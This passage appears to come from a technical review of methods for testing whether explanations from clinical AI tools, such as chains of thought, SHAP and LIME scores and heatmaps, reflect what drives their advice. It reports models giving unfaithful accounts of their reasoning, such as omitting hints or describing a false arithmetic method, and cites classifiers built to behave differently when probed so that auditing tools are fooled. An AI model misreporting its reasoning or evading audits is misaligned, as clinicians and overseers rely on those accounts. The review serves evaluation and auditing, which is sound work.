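Low acknowledgement rates are a large part of the case that a chain of thought does not explain an answer. Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat one as an explanation without further checks. In their view, a faithful chain contains steps that the answer depends on and discloses every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning but waver over whether it is strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

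Part of their argument is that a model processes information along many paths at once, while its text has to present one step after another. When researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough lookup of nearby sums with more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had carried digits, as a schoolchild would, and left out the lookup.

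Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 217 as relying on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning in their methods or safety arguments. Of the 35 medical papers, which the researchers also checked by hand, 14 did this.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable text must leave out most of what a model computed, so the absence of a hint does not show that the rest of the explanation is false. In their tests of three small models on general-knowledge questions, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Many chains that omitted the hint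 had therefore still contributed to the answer.

They next asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. From n chains that followed the hint, of which c mentioned it, they estimated the probability that at least one of k would do so:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. But the measure has to rise with k whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would also reach nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. A clinician normally sees one explanation, so 13% would be the relevant figure.

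Their evidence from mediation analysis is stronger. This method separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question without the hint, x_h the question with it, c and c_h the chains written in response to each, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

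To measure the indirect effect, the researchers pasted the hinted chain onto the unhinted question, much as Linzmayer and Elhadad did with medical chains. With the professor's hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the chains mentioned the professor. The direct effect was often about as large, so part of the hint's influence did not pass through the chain. The software that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint made many errors. However, the researchers repeated the tests based on dots and on individual reasoning steps using only chains with none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

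In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable amount is dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about which failure matters. Suppose the consultant's opinion leads the metformin tool to write at length about good diabetes control, and that text leads it to recommend continuing the drug. Zaman and Srivastava would be right that the text helped to produce the advice. But if the consultant withdrew the opinion, a pharmacist could not tell from the text that the advice needed another look.

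## Testing feature scores and heatmaps

To test a ranked list of factors or a heatmap, the tester alters the record or the image and checks whether the output responds as the scores or colours imply. These displays contain no written reasoning to edit.

### How SHAP and LIME score a feature

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, one of the most common ways of scoring factors, in 2017. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features in the record, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. The score for feature i is:

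φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. Usually, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this patient's values and the others take values from a background group of patients. The formula averages the change in v from adding feature i over every order in which the features could be added.

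Suppose a tool scores each patient from 0 to 1 using only the eGFR and the nephrology referral. It advises stopping metformin when the score is 0.50 or above.

| Features set to this man's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| eGFR of 24 only | 0.80 |
| Referral only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The eGFR adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.50. The referral adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

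LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies that resemble the original record count for more in the fit. The displayed scores are the simple model's coefficients, so they can mislead if it fits the original model poorly. They can also change between runs, because LIME alters the copies at random.

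### What a feature score claims

With typical eGFR values, the score would average 0.60, because the referral alone raises it that far, and the tool would still advise stopping metformin. A clinician who saw "eGFR: +0.50" might expect a normal eGFR to remove that advice, since subtracting 0.50 from the score of 0.90 leaves 0.40. The Shapley value is correct, but it is an average over two situations, and this patient is in only one of them.

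The score also depends on the background group. If the vendor used patients from a kidney clinic who all had an eGFR of 24, the eGFR would get a Shapley value of zero, even though the tool would use it exactly as before. A tester therefore needs to know which patients the vendor used. A later section covers the further complication of how these methods divide credit between correlated features, such as eGFR and creatinine.

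Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For a broad range of models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when a feature changes. The proof shows that this can happen, not how often it happens in hospital software, but it means that nobody can infer the result of a contradiction test from the scores alone.

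### Changing high-ranked and low-ranked features

To test a ranking, the tester changes the top-ranked features, restores them, changes the same number of low-ranked ones, and compares how much the output shifted each time. Suppose a fuller version of the metformin tool ranks eGFR and the referral first, and potassium and age last. Changing eGFR and the referral lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.15, while changing potassium and age lowers it only to 0.88, so the ranking passes for this patient. If changing potassium and age had lowered the score more, the ranking would have misrepresented the tool.

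The edits have to be comparable. Moving the eGFR from 24 to 86 covers much of its usual range, whereas moving potassium from 5.1 to 5.0 mmol/L barely changes it, so the eGFR could appear more influential only because its edit was larger. One remedy is to move every feature to its median among metformin users. The tester should also record whether the recommendation changed, since a fall in the score from 0.90 to 0.55 would leave the advice unchanged.

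SHAP replaces features with values from other patients. A test that repeated those replacements would mostly check the software's arithmetic, so a clinician should choose the test values. Artificial records can also make the scores misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature whenever a record looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial records, they could rank the harmless feature first. The classifiers were designed to deceive and used crime and credit data, but a realistic edit to a real record would have revealed the discrimination.

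### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Much of the recent clinical evidence on displayed scores concerns images. Grad-CAM makes its heatmaps from a late layer of an image classifier. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, often come with an attention map instead. The map shows how heavily the model weighted each patch of the image while producing its answer.

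The usual check compares the heatmap with an area a radiologist has marked. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did this for 520 findings on chest X-rays. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with one classifier and 38.1% with another. The point radiologists chose as most representative fell inside it for 88.8%.

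A heatmap can score a hit without drawing on the patient's image, because many findings occur in predictable places. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested four vision-language models for this problem (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5), using three public datasets and a further group of patients with pneumothorax, or air around the lung. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with radiologists' markings, followed by MedGemma's. But in typical cases the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates built from averaged data, according to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"). Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located findings from the image itself, and only when the finding was far from its usual position.

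A metformin tool could succeed in the same way by displaying "because eGFR is low" beside every warning. This explanation would usually be right, and the flaw would show only when a patient had an unusual reason to stop the drug.

The Hyderabad team also showed 124 cases to two radiologists, who preferred MedGemma's heatmaps even though MAIRA-2's had scored higher on overlap. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, says in The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap, since removing diagnostic information made the maps less accurate. The MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging has accepted the study. Neither news report gives the size of the differences.

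Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, reached a similar result with classifiers. He converted each heatmap into a box and, as controls, shifted the box, placed it at random or centred it in the image. Grad-CAM and an older related method beat the best control on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset, and on two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat the best control on four to seven findings. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met the overlap criterion every time. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, likewise found that GPT-4 located findings well when they had a fixed anatomical position but poorly when the position varied.

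#### Why overlap does not show influence

A heatmap that beats every template may still not show what drove the answer, because a radiologist marks where the disease is and the classifier may have used something else. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a triage model and found that 54.3% located the abnormality acceptably. Another 26.7% missed it entirely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware. Those maps were implausible, but they may have been faithful if the model had learned that patients with pacemakers are sicker. Moving the colour onto the lungs without changing the model would raise the experts' grades and hide any reliance on hardware.

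Qiu's own method shows that a heatmap can agree better with radiologists while being less accurate about what affects the classifier. The method combines a classifier's heatmap with a second map showing where an X-ray looks unusual compared with other patients' X-rays. The combined map overlapped better with radiologists' boxes on a strict measure. But when Qiu covered patches of the image to find out which ones affected the classifier, the combined map matched those patches less well than either standard heatmap did.

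Vendors do not always distinguish localisation from fidelity. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its radiology model, uses the rate at which heatmaps hit the correct region as a "fidelity score", although this measures localisation. It also reports that questions about a pneumothorax and about rib fractures produce different heatmaps. The map therefore depends on the question, but a fixed template for each finding would give the same result. A harder test is to ask about the opposite side of the body. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022) swapped "left" for "right" in text paired with X-rays, and the heatmaps of an earlier model changed little.

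### Hiding the highlighted region

To check whether the highlighted region influenced the answer, a tester hides it and runs the model again, then does the same with an equal area elsewhere in the image. If the highlighted region drove the answer, hiding it should have the larger effect. The comparison is essential because covering any part of the image with a grey rectangle might disturb the model.

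Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran a finer version of this test on several medical vision-language models. They divided each chest X-ray into as many as 256 patches, covered them one at a time with grey, and measured how far each model's preference for its original answer fell. This gave a map of causal influence to compare with the attention map.

For MedGemma-4B, the correlation between the two maps was −0.098 on 474 images, where 1 would mean that they ranked the patches identically. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was −0.117. Both values are close to zero, and MedGemma's was +0.061 on a second dataset, so it is safer to conclude that the attention maps give almost no information about which patches matter than to emphasise the negative sign, as Sadanandan and Behzadan do. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image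 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any influence for its heatmap to locate.

They also ran two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls, to show that a good heatmap would pass the tests. The controls are less reassuring than the study suggests. No vision-language heatmap had more than 22% of its intensity inside the radiologists' markings, but the figure for one of the classifiers was only 20.9%. The study also reports no correlation with the patch-covering map for either classifier, so it doesn't show that a good heatmap would pass that test. An enlarged heart covers many patches, and hiding one leaves the rest visible, much as deleting one mention of a finding leaves the others in the record.

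Hiding the whole marked region avoids that problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and compared the effect with hiding a random area of equal size. On one dataset, hiding the marked region changed the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding the random area did. On another, the difference was only 0.038, which could have been chance. A vendor's result from one hospital's images may therefore not apply to another's.

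#### Whether the model uses the image at all

A heatmap cannot explain an answer that would be the same for any X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. The new patient had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. An ideal model would keep every correct answer when the label was the same and change every correct answer when it was the opposite.

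| Model | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other three models used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed. A language model given no X-rays scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral, so you could not tell from accuracy alone which models were using the image. A clinician could not rely on a model's confidence either, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked.

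#### Testing heatmaps against a verified region

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored heatmaps against image regions already shown to drive a model's answers. To identify these regions, the researchers began with questions that the model answered correctly. They used an image-editing program to replace the finding in the marked region with plausible tissue, then to edit everything outside the region. They kept a case only if the answer changed after the first edit and stayed the same after the second. This left 3,940 cases across six models.

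The table gives the average overlap between the heatmap and the verified region for direct yes-or-no answers, as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Covering patches | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

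Gradient-weighted attention captured nearly all of the verified region, but it did so by highlighting far too much. On VinDr-CXR, about 92% of the area it highlighted was irrelevant. Its performance looks respectable if missed and irrelevant areas aren't measured separately.

MedFocus, the researchers' own method, blacks out anatomical regions such as the heart or the left lung and highlights the one whose loss most reduces the probability of the original answer. In effect, it runs a region-erasure test for every patient. Its lead was largest on ImaGenome, which also supplied its list of anatomical regions, and it was barely ahead of covering patches on VinDr-CXR. The scoring can also penalize a faithful heatmap. If a model used only the edge of a large marked box, a faithful heatmap would highlight that edge and get a low score for overlap. The low scores are therefore good evidence that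 these heatmaps don't recover the marked regions, but weaker evidence that every one of them is unfaithful.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compared attention maps for pairs of scans on which a model's answer changed from wrong to right. On brain and breast scans, the maps for the two answers remained similar, with average similarities of 0.69 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is identical. Those scores leave room for real differences between the maps, but a clinician could easily miss that one accompanied a correct answer and the other a mistake.

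### Randomising the model's weights

A tester with access to the model can also replace its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, with random ones. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes cannot reflect that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test, randomising the weights one layer at a time. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Those two methods largely traced edges in the picture, so their heatmaps looked convincing even when the weights were random.

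Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the test to medical images in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). Five of eight heatmap methods failed on X-rays with pneumothorax, and two of the eight failed on X-rays with pneumonia. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the model's weights and still highlight a region that had no effect on the answer. But the test is quick, and a vendor can run it without radiologists' markings.

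### Explanations for individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam drew on results like these in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) to argue that clinicians should not rely on heatmaps and feature scores to judge a recommendation for an individual patient. One reason is that the explanation is an approximation with its own errors, and a clinician usually can't tell when it has failed.

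People also fill in what a heatmap leaves out. If a map for pneumonia highlights part of the left lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch, the border of the heart, or a texture produced by the scanner. A clinician will tend to assume it was the cloudy patch. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thoroughly validating a system's performance instead, although they accepted that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases. For example, one pacemaker heatmap might be a fluke, but 31 out of 116 are worth investigating.

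Saporta and colleagues supported part of this argument in 2022, when they compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists and found that the methods were consistently worse at locating ten conditions on medical images. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, concludes in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that heatmaps are not reliable enough to validate individual decisions. The study supports the warning about individual patients, but because it measured localisation, it does not show what drove the models' answers.

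In *Explainability and artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), Sandeep Reddy replied to Ghassemi and colleagues, arguing that explanations still have a role in making medical AI accountable. Amann, Vetter and colleagues took a middle position in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), arguing that the value of an explanation depends on how well it has been validated, the setting, the user, and the system's role in the decision. Neither paper shows that an untested heatmap is reliable, but both leave room for explanations that have passed a test.

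Running the test on each patient's image would answer part of the objection. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes a report-writing method from the University at Buffalo that already does something similar. The method compares the model's predictions with and without each anatomical region. If a finding persists when its region is hidden, the method treats it as a possible product of language patterns. For example, a model may report fluid in the lungs whenever it detects an enlarged heart, because the two often occur together.

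Hiding a whole region still can't show whether the model used the cloudy patch or the border of the heart. Xiong and colleagues' edits are more specific because they replace the abnormality with healthy-looking tissue. If "pneumonia" disappears from the model's output after such an edit, the cloudy patch becomes a much more likely cause, provided the editing program didn't also alter the heart border or the scanner's texture.

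## Telling a real response from ordinary variation in output

Suppose a tester changes the man's eGFR from 24 to 86, and the metformin tool switches from "stop" to "continue". The new value may have caused the switch, but the tool might also have switched if it had received the original record again, or if the tester had only reworded a sentence. Each possibility needs its own control. Re-running the original record shows how often the advice changes without an edit. A control edit shows how often the advice changes when the text is different but its clinical meaning is the same.

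### Variation without an edit

A printed rule or a conventional risk score gives the same output every time for the same input, so one repeat is enough to check it. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely next piece, but rounding differences can still change the text, and these depend on what else the server is processing.

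In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured this variation in 14 commercial deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one company's service. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times a day on two days, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's own service, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 11 through Anthropic's. Eight deployments did not allow a temperature of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed it but still changed four verdicts through one of its two services.

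Suzuki's company built a deterministic alternative. The models also judged device documents rather than advising on patients, so a clinical tool may vary more or less than they did. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within each day, but one or two verdicts differed between days. A tester who ran the original records on Monday and the edited ones on Tuesday could mistake that drift for an effect of the edits, so it is safer to alternate between original and edited records.

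On medical exam questions, the variation also depends on the model. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times. The share of questions that got the same answer every time ranged from 92.3% to 100% across models. A deletion score of about 0.1, like those Afolabi and colleagues reported, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model changes its answer when a question is repeated unchanged.

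Software that places orders can vary much more. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave small open models tasks in a simulated record system and ran each task five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of 50 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of those tasks, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured.

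Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that the share of tasks with at least one difference can only rise with more runs, so they report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which was 0.78 for Llama. The pairwise share is the better control here because an edit test also compares one run with another.

### Why rewording matters

A tester can't change a fact in a prose record without changing its wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines several changes. Changing a patient's gender might mean replacing "male" with "female" or changing every pronoun. Each version also alters the text in ways unrelated to gender, and the model may respond to those changes. "The effect of gender" is ambiguous because different ways of writing the same change can have different effects.

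Yang and colleagues took 919 MedQA questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. They swapped the gender in one copy of each question and had a language model paraphrase one sentence in another, changing about the same share of the text. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like clear evidence of gender bias.

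A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). Gender may therefore have a small effect on the larger model's answers, although most of the 7.4% still looks like general sensitivity to wording.

The control edit should be about as large as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the text in a set of patient messages, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the text. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore make the one-word edit seem to have little effect.

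For the metformin record, a good control is to change the eGFR from 24 to 23. This changes the same number as the real edit, but 23 is still a reason to stop the drug. If the tool reads free text, the tester can also write the real edit in several ways, such as "eGFR 86" and "estimated filtration rate of 86", and check that the result holds for each.

### The MedPerturb re-analysis

The paraphrase control can overturn a published finding. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patient cases by swapping or removing gender markers, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding colourful language such as "wow". Four language models and a group of medical students then said whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or a referral. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models' answers more than the humans'.

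Yang and colleagues repeated the model part with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and 100 cases, adding a matched paraphrase for every edit. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. After correction for multiple testing, the edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only five tests, all involving colourful language in the smaller model.

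In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than re-running the original cases did. In 12 of those 14, the edit had no significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, so re-runs would not have been a strict enough control. Yang and colleagues caution that the two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

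A non-significant result in 100 cases doesn't show that gender has no effect. Paraphrasing can also shift the meaning of a clinical text, which makes the control change more answers than it should and can hide a real effect. To check that their method could detect a strong effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The models' answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases. A metformin audit could similarly ask whether the patient's eGFR is below 30. If editing the eGFR changes that answer but not the advice, the tool has read the new value but not acted on it.

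The re-analysis also leaves open whether the models were less stable than the humans. Gourabathina and colleagues based that claim on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. The maximum possible score is low when nearly every answer is the same. In Yang and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 8B recommended tests or a referral in 99% of the original cases. A model with that rate would score only 0.06 even if it never changed an answer, while a person who recommended them half the time and changed 20% of the answers would score 0.19. The higher human scores could therefore partly reflect more varied answers rather than greater stability.

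### Measures for each case

Mutual information and the flip rate are both aggregate measures, which give one number for the whole set of cases and count only final answers. If the probability of "stop metformin" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, neither registers the change. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities case by case. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Matton and colleagues used, and another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which treats the two distributions P and Q symmetrically:

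JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. The tester calculates the divergence for the real edit and the control edit in each case, subtracts the control value from the real one, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

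In simulations with effects of known size, these measures detected moderate effects that the aggregate measures nearly always missed. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real text when they swapped the gender in 1,724 biographies and asked Qwen3-8B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The flip rate was only 0.3 percentage points above the paraphrase control (p = 0.09), but the JSD comparison was highly significant (p = 0.00002). In a regression, swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.55.

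An effect this small would rarely change what a clinician sees, so an auditor should report the flip rate as well. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the auditor can estimate them from repeated runs, for example, by counting how many of 20 answers are "stop".

### How much of a deletion score is noise?

Bolla and colleagues reported how often each model gave the same answer across ten runs of an unedited question, but they did not subtract this variation from their deletion scores. A rough calculation from their published figures shows how much it could affect those scores.

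If a model gives its usual answer in a share p of runs, a re-run differs from that answer with probability 1 − p. The chance that two runs differ from each other is usually higher, because the original run may have given an unusual answer. If the model gives only two different answers, this chance is 2p(1 − p). These two formulas give the range in the second column below.

| Model | Expected from re-runs alone | Changed after a paraphrase | Changed after a deletion |
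|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.08–0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.04–0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08–0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.17–0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.27–0.39 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Random variation could explain OpenBioLLM's entire score of 0.28, as well as the scores of GLM and MiniMax. DeepSeek's score of 0.33 is well above what re-runs would produce, so at least some of the concepts it cited probably affected its answers.

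The calculation assumes that the deletions ran at the same temperature as the repeated questions. Bolla and colleagues give a temperature of 0.7 for the repeated questions but none for the deletions. If the deletions ran at a lower temperature, less of each score would be noise.

The paraphrase column supports the same conclusion, since only DeepSeek, MedGemma and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often after deletions than after paraphrases. But these paraphrases reworded whole questions, so they were larger edits than most deletions. Some may also have lost clinical detail. In the published newborn example, the one paraphrase that changed GPT-4o mini's answer replaced the small jaw and cleft palate in the original with "distinct facial features". A clinician should check control edits for lost detail.

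#### The link between consistency and faithfulness

Random variation could also produce the study's negative correlation between consistency and deletion score (−0.466). Suppose deletions had no effect and a model's answers varied randomly between two options. The deletion score would be 0 on questions where the model gave its usual answer in every run, but it would average 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 where the model did so in 90% of runs, and 0.42 where it did so in 70%. Less consistent answers would therefore get higher "faithfulness" scores, even though no cited concept had affected them.

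Bolla and colleagues could separate this noise from an undecided model's real sensitivity to missing clues by re-running each unedited question at the settings used for the deletion tests. They would score each changed answer as if it had followed a deletion, then subtract the result from the score for the actual deletions. If the correlation disappeared, random variation would be the likely explanation. If it remained, they could delete uncited phrases of similar length to test whether the model was sensitive to the cited concepts in particular or to any missing text.

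### The statistics an audit needs

The basic figure is the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the real edit − flip rate after the control edit

Suppose a tool recommends stopping metformin for 40 patients and gives a low eGFR as the reason. An auditor runs the tool on each patient's original record, a copy with the eGFR changed to 86, and a copy with the eGFR lowered by one point.

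| | One-point change altered the advice | One-point change did not |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR of 86 altered the advice | 4 patients | 14 patients |
| eGFR of 86 did not | 3 patients | 19 patients |

The advice changed for 18 patients (45%) after the real edit and 7 (17.5%) after the control, so the excess flip rate is 27.5 percentage points. An exact McNemar test, which suits paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 17 patients whose advice changed after one edit but not the other. For 14 of them the change followed the real edit, and for 3 it followed the control. If both edits were equally likely to alter the advice, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess is 9 to 46 points.

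The test shows that eGFR affects the advice for some patients, but the tool displayed "because eGFR is low" for all 40. For 22 of them, the advice stayed the same when eGFR was raised to 86. Even if the p-value is small, the auditor still has to find out what led the tool to give the same advice in those cases.

#### Repeated runs

One run per record can misclassify a patient if that run happens to be unusual. Running each version K times and averaging reduces the problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over n cases as:

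variance = [ variance between cases + (average variance within a case ÷ K) ] ÷ n

In Miller's example, two runs per case cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from differences between cases. Once the variation within cases is small, adding cases reduces the variance more than adding runs.

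Averaging repeated runs and comparing models problem by problem make smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on a coding test with 164 problems, a comparison of two models using neither method could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points. Using both lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. The same reasoning applies to two edits of the same patient's record.

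Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the metformin tool normally advises stopping in 55% of runs, it might do so every time at temperature 0. The tool's advice would then be more consistent in the test than in clinical use.

#### Clustering by patient

Five edits to each of 40 patient records give 200 results, but these carry less information than results from 200 patients. If the tool's original answer for one patient was a fluke, all five edits may appear to change it. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

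The simplest remedy is to average the results for each patient before comparing patients, and another is to resample whole patients. The auditor draws 40 patients at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs and edits for each, and calculates the excess flip rate. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of these rates gives a 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. An auditor can run the same check on two sets of re-runs, and a significant result would suggest a fault in the analysis.

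### Stable advice can still come with a false reason

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 nearly always gave the same answer to differently worded prompts, with agreement scores of 0.96 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Such consistency makes a model easier to test, because even a small response to an edit will stand out, but it doesn't show whether the displayed reason is true. The program that reads only the problem list would be perfectly consistent and could still display "because eGFR is 24" every time.

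The reason can also vary while the advice stays the same. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. Bolla and colleagues found that the concepts a model cited for the same question overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average between runs, although different wordings of one concept may have lowered the figure. An auditor should therefore save the displayed reason from every re-run. If the metformin tool cites the eGFR in 60 of 100 runs and the nephrology referral in the other 40, testing only the eGFR leaves the second reason untested.

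## Correlated findings

Re-runs and control edits can show that changing the man's eGFR from 24 to 86 made no difference to the advice, but not why. The tool may be ignoring the eGFR, or it may be responding sensibly to the rest of the record, where his creatinine is still 2.9 and his problem list still includes "CKD stage 4". Correlated findings can also make the edited finding look influential when a tool changes its advice only because the edited record contradicts itself.

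### Half-edited records

Because the laboratory calculates eGFR from creatinine, the two results can't vary independently. The National Kidney Foundation recommends the CKD-EPI 2021 equation for clinical use, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility*, give it in full. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it reduces to:

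eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

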